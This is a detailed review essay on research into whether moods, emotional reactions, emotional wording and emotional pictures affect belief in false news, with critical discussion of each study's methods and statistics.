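In the first of their two studies, Martel and colleagues measured the mood of 409 people with the PANAS, a list of 20 feelings, and then showed them headlines. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers analyzed each feeling separately. For 16 of the 20, people who felt the emotion more strongly rated false headlines as more accurate and were worse at telling true from false. The exceptions were "interested", "alert", "determined" and "attentive". The 16 included "scared" and "hostile" but also "excited" and "inspired", and none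 of them had a significant link with belief in true headlines.

According to the researchers' model, people with the highest negative mood scores rated false headlines 1.45 points above the bottom of the four-point scale, while people with the lowest scores rated them 0.50 points above it. For positive mood, the figures were 0.96 and 0.34. These differences are large, but they compare the two extremes, and most participants felt little emotion, with an average rating of 2.19 out of 5 across the 20 feelings. Martel and colleagues found similar links when they looked only at people with above-average scores.

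Most of the theories fit this pattern poorly. The processing-style theory predicts that unpleasant moods should help people tell true from false, but here they were associated with worse discernment, slightly more strongly than pleasant moods were. Affective intelligence theory suggests that anger and anxiety should have different effects on concordant and discordant headlines, but the results for "hostile" and "nervous" were similar. The default-belief view fits best, since it predicts that any feeling that takes up attention will make it harder to reject falsehoods.

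Careless answers from some participants could also explain the link between mood and belief in false headlines. Martel and colleagues reply that inattentive people would have produced the same link for every word on the list, including "attentive" and "alert". But careful participants presumably give low ratings both to words like "ashamed" and to false headlines, so anyone who clicks at random will score higher on both. Careful participants probably rate "attentive" and true headlines around or above the middle of the scale, and random clicking would not raise those ratings. Carelessness could therefore create a link between most moods and belief in false headlines only, which is roughly what the study found.

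Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, tried to repeat the result in Austria. They preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before seeing the data. Their 422 participants rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false news items about COVID-19 from 0 to 100%. The researchers used the German version of the PANAS and added six words, including "sad", "angry" and "relaxed", to cover feelings the original leaves out.

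They found that neither positive nor negative PANAS scores before reading predicted discernment, and neither did arousal, anger or anxiety. None of the 20 original PANAS words was associated with worse discernment, and "inspired" was associated with better discernment. People who felt more afraid rated false items as slightly more accurate, but this link was not significant after the planned correction for multiple tests.

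A one-unit rise in the negative mood score was associated with a drop in discernment of about 6% of the rating scale in the American study, but less than 1% in the Austrian study. The two samples were almost the same size, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference.

Several differences between the studies might explain it. Martel and colleagues asked how people felt "at this moment", while Lühring and colleagues asked about the last few days in their Austrian questionnaire, and noticed the difference only after they had collected the data. They argue that people draw on their current feelings when they try to recall recent ones. This is plausible, but someone who was miserable on Monday and cheerful by Thursday might still report a middling mood and then judge the news while cheerful. If mood affects belief only while it lasts, a question about the last few days is a poor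 way to detect the effect.

The survey may also have weakened the mood people brought to it. The questionnaire took a median of 47 minutes, and after each news item participants described their first thought, rated the item's accuracy and reported any emotion it had caused. Lühring and colleagues acknowledge that putting feelings into words can weaken them. Writing down a thought before rating an item may also have encouraged people to reflect.

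Lühring and colleagues doubt that the topic matters, because COVID-19 was as divisive in Austria as politics is in the United States. Familiarity with the topic might matter, though. According to research that Schwarz reviews, feelings influence judgement most when people know little about a subject. By the time of the survey in December 2021, most Austrians had been hearing arguments about vaccines for about a year, so mood may have had little influence on their judgements.

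Students on a research seminar recruited the participants, most of whom were left of centre. About a third had a university degree, and most of the rest had finished high school. On average they rated false items at 23% and true ones at 67%. Mood has less room to affect ratings in a group that already rejects most of the false items. But individual scores still varied considerably, and the American study found its effect in people who also rated false headlines low.

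Lühring and colleagues removed anyone who finished in under 20 minutes and checked for people who gave the same answer throughout. If careless answers created part of the American correlation, it should be smaller in a sample screened this way.

Lühring and colleagues argue that their preregistered result should count for more than an exploratory one. That seems right for the broad claim that emotional people are worse judges of news. Their study is a weaker test of the narrower claim that a strong mood while reading impairs judgement, because their mood questionnaire covered the last few days. They doubted the broad claim from the start and thought accuracy was more likely to be linked to people's reactions to the news items, as their exploratory analyses later suggested.

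### Changing people's mood before they read news

Both studies measured people's existing moods, so neither could show that mood caused anything. People who often feel strong emotions may differ from others in age, personality or education, and any of these could affect how they judge news. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning moods at random.

Loughnan (2023), in *Mood, Threat, and Gamified Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, came closest to this with headlines. The preregistered experiment, for a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, put 368 UK residents in a happy or sad mood. They then either played *Go Viral!*, a short game that teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques, or watched a control video. Afterwards, sad participants were better than happy ones at telling reliable headlines from unreliable ones, as Forgas's work would predict.

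Loughnan concludes that happiness lowered discernment and sadness raised it. But the design had no neutral group, so it shows only that the two moods differed. Sadness may have helped, happiness may have hurt, or both. Tests of such games also usually define an unreliable headline as one that uses manipulative techniques, and such a headline can still be true. The result gives the processing-style theory some support, but a single student thesis is weak evidence. Calvillo, Ocampo and Velazquez (2022), in *Emotion and headlines evaluation experiment 2*, registered a plan for a more direct test, with happy and sad moods and headlines that were either true or false.

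Sadness and happiness are also less urgent to study than anger and fear, because public worry about false news centres on the latter two. Dolan (2026), in *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, describes a recent study of moral anger, but the study measured sharing, which can rise without any change in what people believe.

### Telling people to rely on emotion

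Martel and colleagues suspected that emotional people judge news badly because they rely on their emotions. In Study 2 they tried to change that reliance directly, without manipulating mood. They ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk and one through Lucid, a company whose survey participants resemble the US population more closely than Mechanical Turk's do. The four experiments had 3,884 participants in total.

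At the start of each experiment, one group read that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions. Their instructions ended with "Please assess the news headlines by relying on emotion, rather than reason." A second group read a matching text in favour of reason. In three of the experiments, a control group read neither text. Participants then rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The first experiment used only false headlines, and the third used only headlines that favoured the participant's own side.

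People reported following the instructions at least to some extent. The table shows their average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to questions about how much they had used emotion and reason. It also shows the headline ratings estimated from the researchers' statistical model of all four experiments.

| | Control | Emotion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use of emotion (1–5) | 2.50 | 3.47 | 2.06 |
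| Reported use of reason (1–5) | 3.90 | 2.91 | 4.14 |
| False headlines, points above scale minimum | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| True headlines, points above scale minimum | 2.51 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| Gap between true and false | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.32 |

The emotion group believed false headlines more than the control group did (p = .003) and more than the reason group did (p = .028). Belief in false headlines rose from 1.20 to 1.32, or 0.12 points on a six-point scale. Martel and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 10%, which is correct but makes it sound bigger than it is. Belief in true headlines hardly differed, and the emotion group still rated them well above false ones.

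The evidence on discernment is weaker. The gap between true and false headlines did not differ significantly among the three groups overall (p = .069). In pairwise comparisons, the emotion group had a smaller gap than the control group (p = .048) and the reason group (p = .031). These results are suggestive, but three groups allow three such comparisons, and each one raises the chance of a false positive.

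Martel and colleagues predicted in their preregistrations that analytic thinking would improve discernment. But the experiments provide no evidence that telling people to use reason helps them judge news, since the reason group did no better than the control group (p = .821). The control group already reported relying much more on reason than on emotion, so the instruction may have changed little.

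None of the published analyses followed the preregistered plan. Martel and colleagues had intended to average each participant's ratings and compare the groups in each experiment. They later decided that this could give biased results because it ignores differences between headlines, so they analysed every rating separately and pooled the four experiments. The statistical reason is good, and they decided to pool only after deciding to run no more experiments. Still, they chose this method after registering a different one, which makes p-values close to .05 harder to trust.

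The Lucid experiment, with 1,175 participants, found essentially no effect of the instructions. With that experiment excluded, the results from Mechanical Turk were stronger, and the overall test of discernment was significant (p = .011). Lucid participants followed the instructions less closely, so Martel and colleagues suggest that many may not have been paying attention. They also note that the Lucid estimate was imprecise and did not differ significantly from the overall one. But the null result came from the sample most like the general public, and people who do many online studies may be better at giving researchers what they seem to want.

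Martel and colleagues call their instruction to rely on emotion "somewhat heavy-handed" and accept that participants may have guessed what the study was about. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because someone who has just agreed to use feeling instead of logic may report how true a headline feels without believing it any more than they otherwise would. Following an instruction to think emotionally may also have little in common with actually being upset.

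Among the 1,089 people in the control groups, who did not receive the instruction, those who said they had used more emotion gave higher ratings to false headlines but not to true ones. Those who said they had used more reason gave higher ratings to true headlines but did not give lower ratings to false ones. Participants reported this after rating the headlines, so someone who had found several false stories convincing and upsetting might have concluded that they had been using emotion. Martel and colleagues measured mood in the first study and reliance on emotion in the second, so they could not check whether people in stronger moods rely more on emotion.

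The instruction probably made some Mechanical Turk workers rate false headlines slightly higher, but it is less clear why it affected only the false ones. Relying on emotion might make people less able to notice implausible claims. Alternatively, the false headlines may have been more emotional than the true ones, in which case people who judged by feeling would have had stronger feelings to base their ratings on. Martel and colleagues did not match the headlines for how emotional they were, and they say it is unclear whether the effect would remain if they had.

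## Emotional reactions to true and false headlines

An emotional reaction to a headline, unlike a mood the reader was already in, may result from believing it, so a link between reaction and belief is hard to interpret. Suppose a false headline reports that a hospital turned away a dying child, and a reader is furious. The anger may have made the report seem true. Or the reader may have believed it immediately and become angry at the hospital, or recognised it as made up and become angry at whoever wrote it.

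Most studies of emotional reactions record what people felt and what they believed at about the same time, so a positive correlation between anger and belief cannot show which came first. Anger may make people believe a headline, or believing it may make them angry. Disbelief may also make people angry, which would produce a negative correlation. If some readers are angry because they believe a headline and others because they doubt it, the two effects may cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

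### Feeling something and believing it

Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, asked 998 people on Mechanical Turk about 16 political headlines each, from a pool balanced for truth and political slant. Participants said whether each headline described a real event. They also picked any of six emoticons (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) that matched how the headline made them feel, or said none did.

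Participants reported at least one emotion for 69.9% of false headlines and 68.7% of true ones, so the false headlines in this set were no more emotional than the true ones. Martel and colleagues had not matched their headlines for emotion, so false headlines may simply provoke more of it. This result makes that explanation less likely, although another set of headlines could differ.

Participants were much more likely to believe headlines that had made them feel something. When they reported an emotion, the odds of belief (the chance that someone believes a headline divided by the chance that they don't) were about 3.3 times as high for true headlines and 4.2 times as high for false ones. Most of this is a difference in response bias, because belief was higher for both. The increase was larger for false headlines, so truth discernment was slightly worse (p = .02).

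Bago and colleagues warn that the difference in discernment may be a ceiling effect. If unemotional readers already believe 90% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, a feeling that makes people more trusting can add at most 10 points for true headlines but far more for false ones. Using odds instead of percentages partly solves this problem. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 for every headline would raise belief to 97% and 47%, and the two changes would count as equal in the researchers' model. But emotion may not change the odds by the same factor for every headline, so the problem could remain.

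Anger, by contrast, was associated with better discernment, but only on discordant headlines. Disgust was associated with worse discernment, as was happiness on discordant headlines. Fear, sadness and surprise had no significant association with discernment. The result for anger does not fit well with the theory that angry people feel certain and therefore check less. It makes more sense if many angry readers had already decided that a story favouring the other side was untrue.

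Half of the participants reported their emotions before judging accuracy and half did so afterwards. Those who judged accuracy first reported emotions less often (65.6% of the time, against 73%), but the order did not significantly change the link between emotion and belief. This does not show whether the emotion or the belief came first, because people may form a view of a headline while reading it, before they answer either question.

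Participants were also more willing to share headlines that made them feel something. Emotion had no clear link with sharing discernment. The estimates suggested worse discernment on discordant headlines and better on concordant ones, but neither effect was statistically significant.

### Telling readers to control their emotions

If emotional reactions cause poor judgement, weakening those reactions should improve judgement. Bago and colleagues tested this in three more experiments on Mechanical Turk, using two techniques for regulating emotion. Reappraisal means thinking about something in less emotional terms, such as when a surgeon treats a wound as a technical problem. Suppression means hiding a feeling.

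In Study 2, one group read an instruction to take a detached attitude and think about the headlines in a way that would make them feel less. Another read an instruction to behave so that an observer could not tell they felt anything. A control group read neither instruction. For the first two groups, the instructions reappeared after every fourth headline.

The table shows how much better or worse each group's discernment was than the control group's. The figures are differences in log-odds, so zero means no effect and a positive number means better discernment.

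| Experiment | Participants | Instruction | Difference in discernment (b) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 1,007 | Both combined | 0.24 | .08 |
| | | Suppression | 0.34 | .02 |
| | | Reappraisal | 0.12 | .41 |
| Study 3 | 3,001 | Suppression | −0.05 | .46 |
| Study 4 | 3,032 | Suppression | −0.12 | .16 |
| Studies 2–4 pooled | 6,702 | Suppression | −0.03 | .59 |

The preregistered analysis of Study 2 combined the two instruction groups and found no significant benefit. After looking at a graph of the results, Bago and colleagues compared each group with the control group separately, and suppression seemed to help. They treated this as only a hint and calculated that they would need about 3,000 participants for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They recruited that many for each of the next two experiments.

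Study 3 used the same headlines as before. Study 4 used newer ones that had scored high for anger, anxiety or amusement in earlier tests, and it displayed the instruction above every headline. Neither experiment showed a benefit. In Study 4, 94% of participants passed both attention checks, and excluding the others made no real difference.

The pooled estimate is close to zero and fairly precise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.14 to 0.08, well below the 0.34 that had looked promising in Study 2. This is good evidence that telling people to hide their feelings does not help them spot false news.

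The result is much weaker evidence that emotion has no effect on judgement, because nobody checked whether the participants felt less. Bago and colleagues think the instructions probably worked, since similar ones had changed people's decisions in moral dilemmas and economic games. But the two large experiments tested only suppression, which means not showing a feeling, and someone alone at a computer can keep a straight face and still be as angry as before. Only 338 people received the reappraisal instruction, which aims to reduce the feeling itself.

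Bago and colleagues also considered whether the suppression instruction had reduced anger more than other emotions. Anger was associated with better discernment in Study 1, so reducing it might have cancelled out any benefit from reducing the other emotions. If so, suppression should have harmed discernment most on the headlines that provoked the most anger. On those headlines, it slightly improved discernment when they were concordant (p = .04) and had no significant effect when they were discordant. This counts against the explanation, but the analysis was unplanned and the researchers advise caution about it.

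### Anger at a claim and anger at a lie

Lühring and colleagues, whose Austrian study found no link between prior mood and discernment, also asked participants how each news item made them feel. In exploratory analyses, false items provoked less joy than true ones and more anger, by 0.67 points on a six-point scale. Anxiety and sadness did not differ significantly.

Participants in the study wrote down their first thought about each item before rating its accuracy, which gives unusually direct evidence of why they were angry. The words that most distinguished comments on false items from comments on true ones included "bullshit", "fake", "nonsense" and "disbelief", along with words for anger and irritation. Words expressing anger made up 3.7% of the words written about false items and 1.1% of those about true ones. Many participants seem to have been angry because they could see that the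 item was false.

Others were probably angry at false headlines because they believed them. Anger at false headlines was highest among the people who were best and worst at telling true from false, and lower among those in between. The curve is shallow, and a model that allowed for it explained only about 2% more of the variation in anger than a straight line did. Still, a study that looked only for a straight-line relationship could miss a real one.

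Participants' existing beliefs also mattered. Before seeing the news, they rated their agreement with nine statements about COVID-19, eight of them common misconceptions. Those who agreed more with the misconceptions were angrier at true items and slightly less angry at false ones. So people tended to be angry at news that contradicted their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were correct, which suggests that disbelief often caused the anger.

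The more anxious a false item made people, the more accurate they thought it was, and anxious reactions were associated with being worse at telling true items from false ones. The false items included stories about supposed side effects of health measures, which would frighten people who believed them more than people who didn't. Anxiety might also have made some readers quicker to believe what they read. Participants rated accuracy before they reported their emotions, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

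Only 4.5% of this mostly left-leaning sample were unvaccinated. In a sample with more people inclined to believe the false items, anger at those items might more often have been a sign of belief.

Tweets offer some evidence that people get angry at falsehoods, though they show emotional language rather than what the writers felt. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) compared tweets from 2020 and 2021 that supported misinformation with tweets that opposed it. The opposing tweets scored higher for anger, sadness and disgust, but the differences were small. For anger, a randomly chosen opposing tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen supporting one about 55% of the time, if ties are split equally.

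### Happiness, surprise and the content of the news

Pleasant reactions can also go with poor judgement, though research on false news often concentrates on anger and fear. For *Happiness and surprise are associated with worse truth discernment of COVID-19 headlines*, Rosenzweig, Bago and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,341 Facebook users in Nigeria in early April 2020. Each participant saw five true and five false headlines and reported their reactions with emojis. Seventy percent of participants believed most of the false headlines they saw.

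As in the American study, people who felt any emotion were more likely to believe both true and false headlines, and their discernment was worse. Happiness was linked to more belief in both, especially false ones. Surprise was linked to more belief in false headlines and less in true ones. Both emotions were also linked to worse discernment in sharing. Anger and disgust were linked to less belief overall but had no significant link to discernment.

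Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the affect heuristic, rejecting headlines that made them angry or disgusted. This heuristic would not explain why frightened participants believed headlines more, since fear is unpleasant too. More plausibly, belief caused the fear, because a threat mainly frightens people who think it is real.

The same explanation may account for conflicting findings about happiness. In Nigeria, happy reactions went with worse discernment, but in Austria joy went with better discernment. Half of the true items in the Austrian study reported that vaccines were safe or beneficial, so people who believed them had reason to be pleased. The Nigerian headlines included stories about potential cures at a time when there was no vaccine. If more of the good news was in the false headlines, people who believed them would have been happier. The link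 between happiness and discernment could then depend on whether the good news in a study was mostly true or mostly false.

This is a particular danger with only ten headlines. Rosenzweig and colleagues randomised whether participants reported their emotions or their beliefs first, and the order did not affect the relationship between the two. That does not remove the danger, because the same headlines carry good news in either order.

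### Emotions recorded before the judgement

Measuring people's emotions before they judge a claim seems a better way to establish cause and effect. Han, Cha and Lee (2020), in *Anger contributes to the spread of COVID-19 misinformation*, asked 513 South Korean adults whether they were angry and afraid about the outbreak. They then asked which of 12 false claims, such as that hair dryers kill the virus, were scientifically credible. Because the emotions were about the pandemic and came before participants saw the claims, the study measured prior mood rather than reactions to misinformation.

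Angrier people believed more of the false claims, but mainly if they were conservative. In the researchers' regression, each extra point of anger on a six-point scale was associated with believing about 0.5 more of them among the most conservative participants, 0.1 more among centrists and 0.3 fewer among the most liberal. Fear was not significantly linked to belief. Angrier people were also more willing to share the claims, but only to the extent that they believed them.

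The contrast between anger and fear is not clear-cut. The *Supplemental appendix* to Han, Cha and Lee (2020) reports almost identical simple correlations with belief in the false claims, .10 for anger and .11 for fear. The two emotions often occurred together, and the link between fear and belief disappeared only in a regression that also included anger, ideology, age and other characteristics.

The study included no true claims for people to judge, so it cannot show whether angry conservatives were worse at telling true from false or readier to accept any health advice. The title also overstates the findings, because a single survey cannot show that anger caused the beliefs. People who already held false beliefs about the virus may have had more to be angry about.

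In *Sad but true*, Halko, Halonen and colleagues (2026) recorded people's reactions to statements as they read them. In a Finnish laboratory, 62 people each read 32 short political statements, half true and half false. The researchers made each false statement by subtly altering a true one. Each statement stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and participants then rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Meanwhile, software analysed video of their faces for signs of seven emotions, and the researchers compared the first five seconds of reading with the moments just before.

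When participants' faces showed more anger or sadness, they then trusted both true and false statements more, but these expressions were not associated with worse discernment between the two. The increase in trust was small, at 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of either expression, compared with a gap of about 12 points between true and false statements. Adding the facial, heart-rate and skin measurements to a model did not improve its predictions of which statements people would trust.

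Links between trust and several emotions looked stronger among the most conservative quarter of participants, and in that group more fearful expressions went with less trust, but the group had only 16 people. *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Halko as warning against concluding that emotions simply make people irrational.

Asking people what they feel can change the feeling, and filming their faces avoids this. However, the software infers emotion from muscle movements, so it might classify a reader who frowns in concentration as angry. Five seconds is also long enough to read a short statement and begin to believe it. Halko and colleagues accept that trust may have caused the expressions, but they find it more plausible that the expressions reflect immediate emotional responses.

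### The evidence for each emotion

The table compares the four studies that measured reactions to individual headlines or statements. It leaves out Han and colleagues, who measured emotions about the pandemic as a whole. "No clear link" means the researchers found no statistically significant relationship in their full sample.

| Reaction | Bago and colleagues (US politics) | Rosenzweig and colleagues (COVID-19, Nigeria) | Lühring and colleagues (COVID-19, Austria) | Halko and colleagues (Finnish politics) |
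|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Better discernment on discordant headlines | Less belief overall | Highest among the best and worst discerners | More trust overall |
| Disgust | Worse discernment | Less belief overall | Not measured | No clear link |
| Fear or anxiety | No clear link with discernment | More belief overall | More belief in false items, worse discernment | No clear link |
| Sadness | More belief overall | No clear link | Slightly more belief overall | More trust overall |
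| Happiness or joy | More belief overall, worse discernment on discordant headlines | More belief overall, worse discernment | More belief in true items, better discernment | Less trust in true statements |
| Surprise | More belief overall | More belief in false headlines, less in true ones | Not measured | No clear link |

Anger has the least consistent link with belief, as one would expect if some people are angry at events they believe happened and others at claims they reject. The mix would vary with the country, the topic and the participants' politics. Fear and sadness are more consistent. Where researchers found a link in their full sample, people who felt these emotions believed the claims more. This fits the idea that emotion follows belief, whereas the affect heuristic predicts that people who react unpleasantly to a claim will believe it less. An exception is the small group of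 conservative Finns, who trusted statements less when they looked more afraid.

None of this rules out an effect of emotion on belief. A reader might believe a frightening report, become afraid, and then be even less inclined to doubt it. The correlations would look much the same whether or not the fear reduced the reader's doubt.

### Establishing which comes first

To find out whether emotional reactions affect belief, researchers would need to change how people interpret their feelings without changing the headlines. Schwarz describes a persuasion study that took this approach with a frightening message, which lost its effect on people who thought a pill was causing their fear. An experiment on news could give everyone headphones playing a quiet hum and tell a randomly chosen half that the hum tends to make people tense and irritable. That half should find upsetting headlines less convincing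 than the other half does if people treat their reactions as evidence, but equally convincing if the reactions merely follow from belief.

The same experiment could test whether beliefs also affect emotions by telling other randomly chosen participants whether fact-checkers had found each headline true or false, then asking how it made them feel. If belief causes fear, a frightening headline should frighten people more when they are told it is true. If recognising a lie causes anger, some headlines should make people angrier when they are told the headlines are false.

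The true and false headlines would need the same proportions of good and bad news, or the researchers could mistake pleasure at good news for poor judgement. A separate group should report how the headlines make them feel, so that the researchers can check for the intended emotions without asking the main participants to think about their feelings. The sample would also need to be large, because Bago and colleagues needed about 3,000 people to test reliably for an effect as big as the one in Study 2, and a real effect of emotion on discernment could well be smaller.

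## Emotional wording and pictures

Emotional posts usually differ from calm ones in their claims as well as their wording. A post about a murdered child will probably contain stronger language than one about a bus timetable, but people may believe it more or less readily for reasons unrelated to the language. Researchers who only compare belief in emotional and calm posts cannot tell whether the wording or the claim made the difference. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* that earlier research on emotional language and misinformation had this problem.

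Phillips and colleagues addressed this by writing a calm and an emotional version of each claim. In an invented example, "City to charge residents for using parks" might become "Disgusting: greedy city to charge struggling residents for using parks". Both versions report the same charge, so any difference in belief should come from the language. However, the researchers acknowledge that emotional words change a claim to some extent. The second version here also asserts that the city is greedy, and a reader could believe the news about the charge but reject that judgement.

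### Belief in calm and emotional versions

Studies 1a and 1b used false claims from Snopes and other fact-checkers, and varied only the negative emotional language in them. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In Study 1a, each participant saw three claims, either all calm or all emotional. In Study 1b, each participant rated four different claims, two calm and two emotional. In both studies, some participants saw a fact-check before rating the claims.

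Study 1c added true headlines by reanalysing the control group from an experiment in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated 32 headlines based on real news, half of them true, and saw only one version of each.

The table shows how much less participants believed the emotional versions. Ratings ran from 1 to 5 in the first two studies and from 1 to 6 in the third.

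| Study | Participants | Claims | Drop in points | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,005 | 3 false | 0.33 | 4.1% |
| 1b | 1,002 | 10 false | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1c | 509 | 16 false, 16 true | 0.35 for false, 0.14 for true | 7.5% |

The drops in points in Studies 1a and 1b are almost identical and cover only people who saw no fact-check. The percentages seem to differ because they also include people who did see one. A drop of 0.33 points on a scale that ends at 5 is at least 6.6%, so the 4.1% figure cannot describe only people who saw no fact-check.

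Fact-checks lowered belief in the emotional versions less than in the calm ones (41% less in Study 1a and 32.9% less in Study 1b). Phillips and colleagues suggest that people already doubted the emotional versions and so had less belief to lose. This explanation is simpler than the idea that emotional wording makes falsehoods harder to correct. Ratings near the bottom of the scale also have little room to fall.

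The first two studies measured belief by averaging two answers, one about whether the claim was true and one about how far the participant agreed with it. A participant put off by the tone might not say they agreed with a claim they thought was true. This probably matters little, because the two answers were very closely related and the drop was similar in Study 1c, where participants judged only accuracy.

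In Studies 1a and 1b, people who were in a more negative mood beforehand believed the false claims more, as in the American study by Martel and colleagues, but their mood did not change the effect of emotional wording. Neither study included true claims, so this link does not show that these people were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### More discernment and more doubt about true news

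In Study 1c, emotional wording reduced belief in both true and false headlines, but the reduction was 2.5 times as large for false ones. The researchers' regression implies that truth discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, grew from 1.79 points with calm wording to 2.00 with emotional wording.

Whether emotional wording makes people's beliefs more accurate overall depends on what share of the emotional headlines they read are false. If we measure error as the distance between each rating and the correct end of the scale, emotional wording removes 0.35 points of error for each false headline and adds 0.14 points for each true one. These effects balance when about 29% of the headlines are false. Half were false in Study 1c, so emotional wording reduced error overall. If only 5 out of 100 emotional headlines were false, the wording would remove a total of 1.75 points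 of error and add 13.3.

Phillips and colleagues make the same point in general terms, warning that emotional language in ordinary news may do harm by making people doubt true stories. How wary readers should be depends on how much emotionally worded news is false, and that share could be higher than it is for news overall. Phillips and colleagues cite several studies in which deceptive posts contained more emotional language than reliable ones. Readers may therefore be right to treat emotional language as a warning sign, but true news is so much more common than false news that most emotional headlines could still be true.

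### Large differences between claims

The effect of emotional wording varied a lot between claims. Phillips and colleagues estimated it separately for each of the 45 claims in the three studies and found an average drop of 0.22 points, with an I² of 88.67%. This means that about 89% of the variation between estimates reflected real differences rather than chance.

The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.27 points, larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, emotional wording would increase belief in roughly one claim in five. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the topic, or whether a claim blames somebody, might explain why the effect differs between claims, but they had too few claims to test this. Study 1a is especially vulnerable to this variation because it used only three claims.

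The effect may also depend on what readers have to judge. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), AI added emotional framing to fallacious arguments, such as "Sometimes flu vaccines don't work; therefore vaccines are useless". The framing made people worse at detecting the fallacies. Readers can doubt a headline because its wording seems unprofessional, but to find a fallacy they must follow the reasoning. Emotional words may distract them from it. The comparison with Phillips and colleagues is loose, because two of the four kinds of framing added a whole sentence to the argument, which may have changed its content.

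Researchers also disagree about what to call such wording. Phillips and colleagues say the headlines in Study 1c vary in emotional language, while Pennycook and colleagues say they vary in emotional manipulation, an attempt to persuade through feelings. The two overlap, but a eulogy can be emotional without being manipulative. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* found that emotional language and emotional manipulation affected attention and engagement differently.

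### Doubting the writer or disliking the feeling

Emotional wording might lower belief because it upsets readers, which would fit the affect heuristic. Alternatively, readers might take strong language as a sign that the writer is unreliable, whether or not it upsets them.

Study 1b tried to distinguish these explanations. The researchers used pretest ratings from other people to choose five pairs in which the emotional version provoked significantly stronger negative feelings than the calm one, and five in which it did not. If readers' feelings caused the drop in belief, the drop should have been larger in the first five pairs. Emotional wording reduced belief in both sets, which suggests that the wording itself was at least partly responsible.

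Phillips and colleagues contradict themselves on which set showed the larger drop. In their results section, they report that the belief gap was 66.6% smaller for the pairs that differed significantly in the feelings they provoked, but in their discussion they write that these pairs, if anything, drew more scepticism. The results section is more likely to be correct, because its regression coefficient (0.16) is positive, which fits a smaller gap.

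Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the pretest ratings mix emotional reactions with emotional language, which the comparison was meant to separate. The researchers asked people how the statements made them feel, but also told them to rate how much emotion the message communicated and to think about its framing. Belief could also have affected the ratings, because readers who find a strongly worded claim ridiculous may feel no more afraid of it than of the calm version. They would then believe the strongly worded version much less but report similar feelings about both.

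Phillips and colleagues suggest that emotional language may make a writer seem less educated or of lower social status, but they did not ask participants what they thought of the writers.

### Community Notes and engagement on X

People asked to rate accuracy in an experiment may notice emotional wording that they would ignore in a feed. To get evidence from outside the laboratory, Phillips and colleagues studied Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which users add corrections or missing context to other people's posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if a diverse set of users finds it helpful.

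The researchers analysed 58,358 notes attached to 33,591 posts from January 2021 to April 2023, using software to estimate how much of each text was positive or negative. When negative language rose from about 7% to 60% of a note, the predicted chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 63% to 49%. Positive language varied less but was also associated with lower ratings. When it rose from about 1.5% to 16%, the predicted chance fell from 58% to 54%.

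An earlier analysis by Pröllochs found that more positive notes seemed more helpful. Phillips and colleagues point out that Pröllochs used a single score, positive minus negative, so a note can score higher just by being less negative.

Among the posts themselves, however, those with more emotional language received more likes and retweets. The researchers accounted for factors such as post length and the poster's number of followers. As negative language rose from about 2% to 87%, expected retweets increased from 2,281 to 3,047 and expected likes from 12,185 to 14,057. Positive language was also associated with more of both.

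Phillips and colleagues conclude that emotional wording can attract attention while making a text less credible. This is plausible, but their data from X compare ratings of notes with engagement with posts. The data don't include ratings of how believable the posts were or counts of how often people shared the notes. The CHATR Lab at the University of California, Davis, partly fills this gap with a study of 49,270 Facebook posts by American fact-checking organisations. More emotional posts drew more engagement, so emotional language may attract attention even in corrections.

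The Community Notes analysis also has a confound that the experiments removed. An angrily worded note may cite weaker evidence than a calm one, or correct a more divisive post, and either could lower its ratings. Helpfulness ratings are also an imperfect measure of belief, because users may believe a note and still find it rude. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found that notes with more persuasive elements received slightly higher helpfulness ratings overall, although raters penalised some techniques. This does not contradict the finding by Phillips and colleagues, because persuasion involves more than emotion, but it suggests that people object to particular kinds of wording more than to persuasion in general.

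### Emotional pictures

Pictures seem to have the opposite effect. Vlasceanu, Goebel and Coman (2020), in *The Emotion-Induced Belief Amplification Effect*, tested 42 statements, half of them true (for example, "There are more jails than colleges in the U.S."). Participants first rated the accuracy of every statement from 1 to 100. They then saw all the statements again, 6 with an emotional picture, 18 with a neutral picture and 18 with a blank image, and answered simple questions, such as whether the scene was indoors. Finally, they rated the statements again without pictures.

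The researchers ran the experiment twice and preregistered the second run. The table shows the average rise in belief between the first and last ratings.

| Picture | Experiment 1 (102 people) | Experiment 2 (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 8.50 | 7.57 |
| Neutral | 6.10 | 5.21 |
| None | 5.17 | 4.01 |

Belief rose even without a picture, consistent with the illusory truth effect. In both experiments, emotional pictures raised belief by about 2.4 points more than neutral ones, a small difference. The researchers had matched the two kinds of picture for how well they represented the statement, so the emotional ones should not have provided better evidence. However, the emotional pictures were both more unpleasant and more arousing, so the experiments cannot show which quality mattered.

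The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements, which suggests a change in response bias. But each participant saw only six statements with emotional pictures, too few for a sensitive test of discernment.

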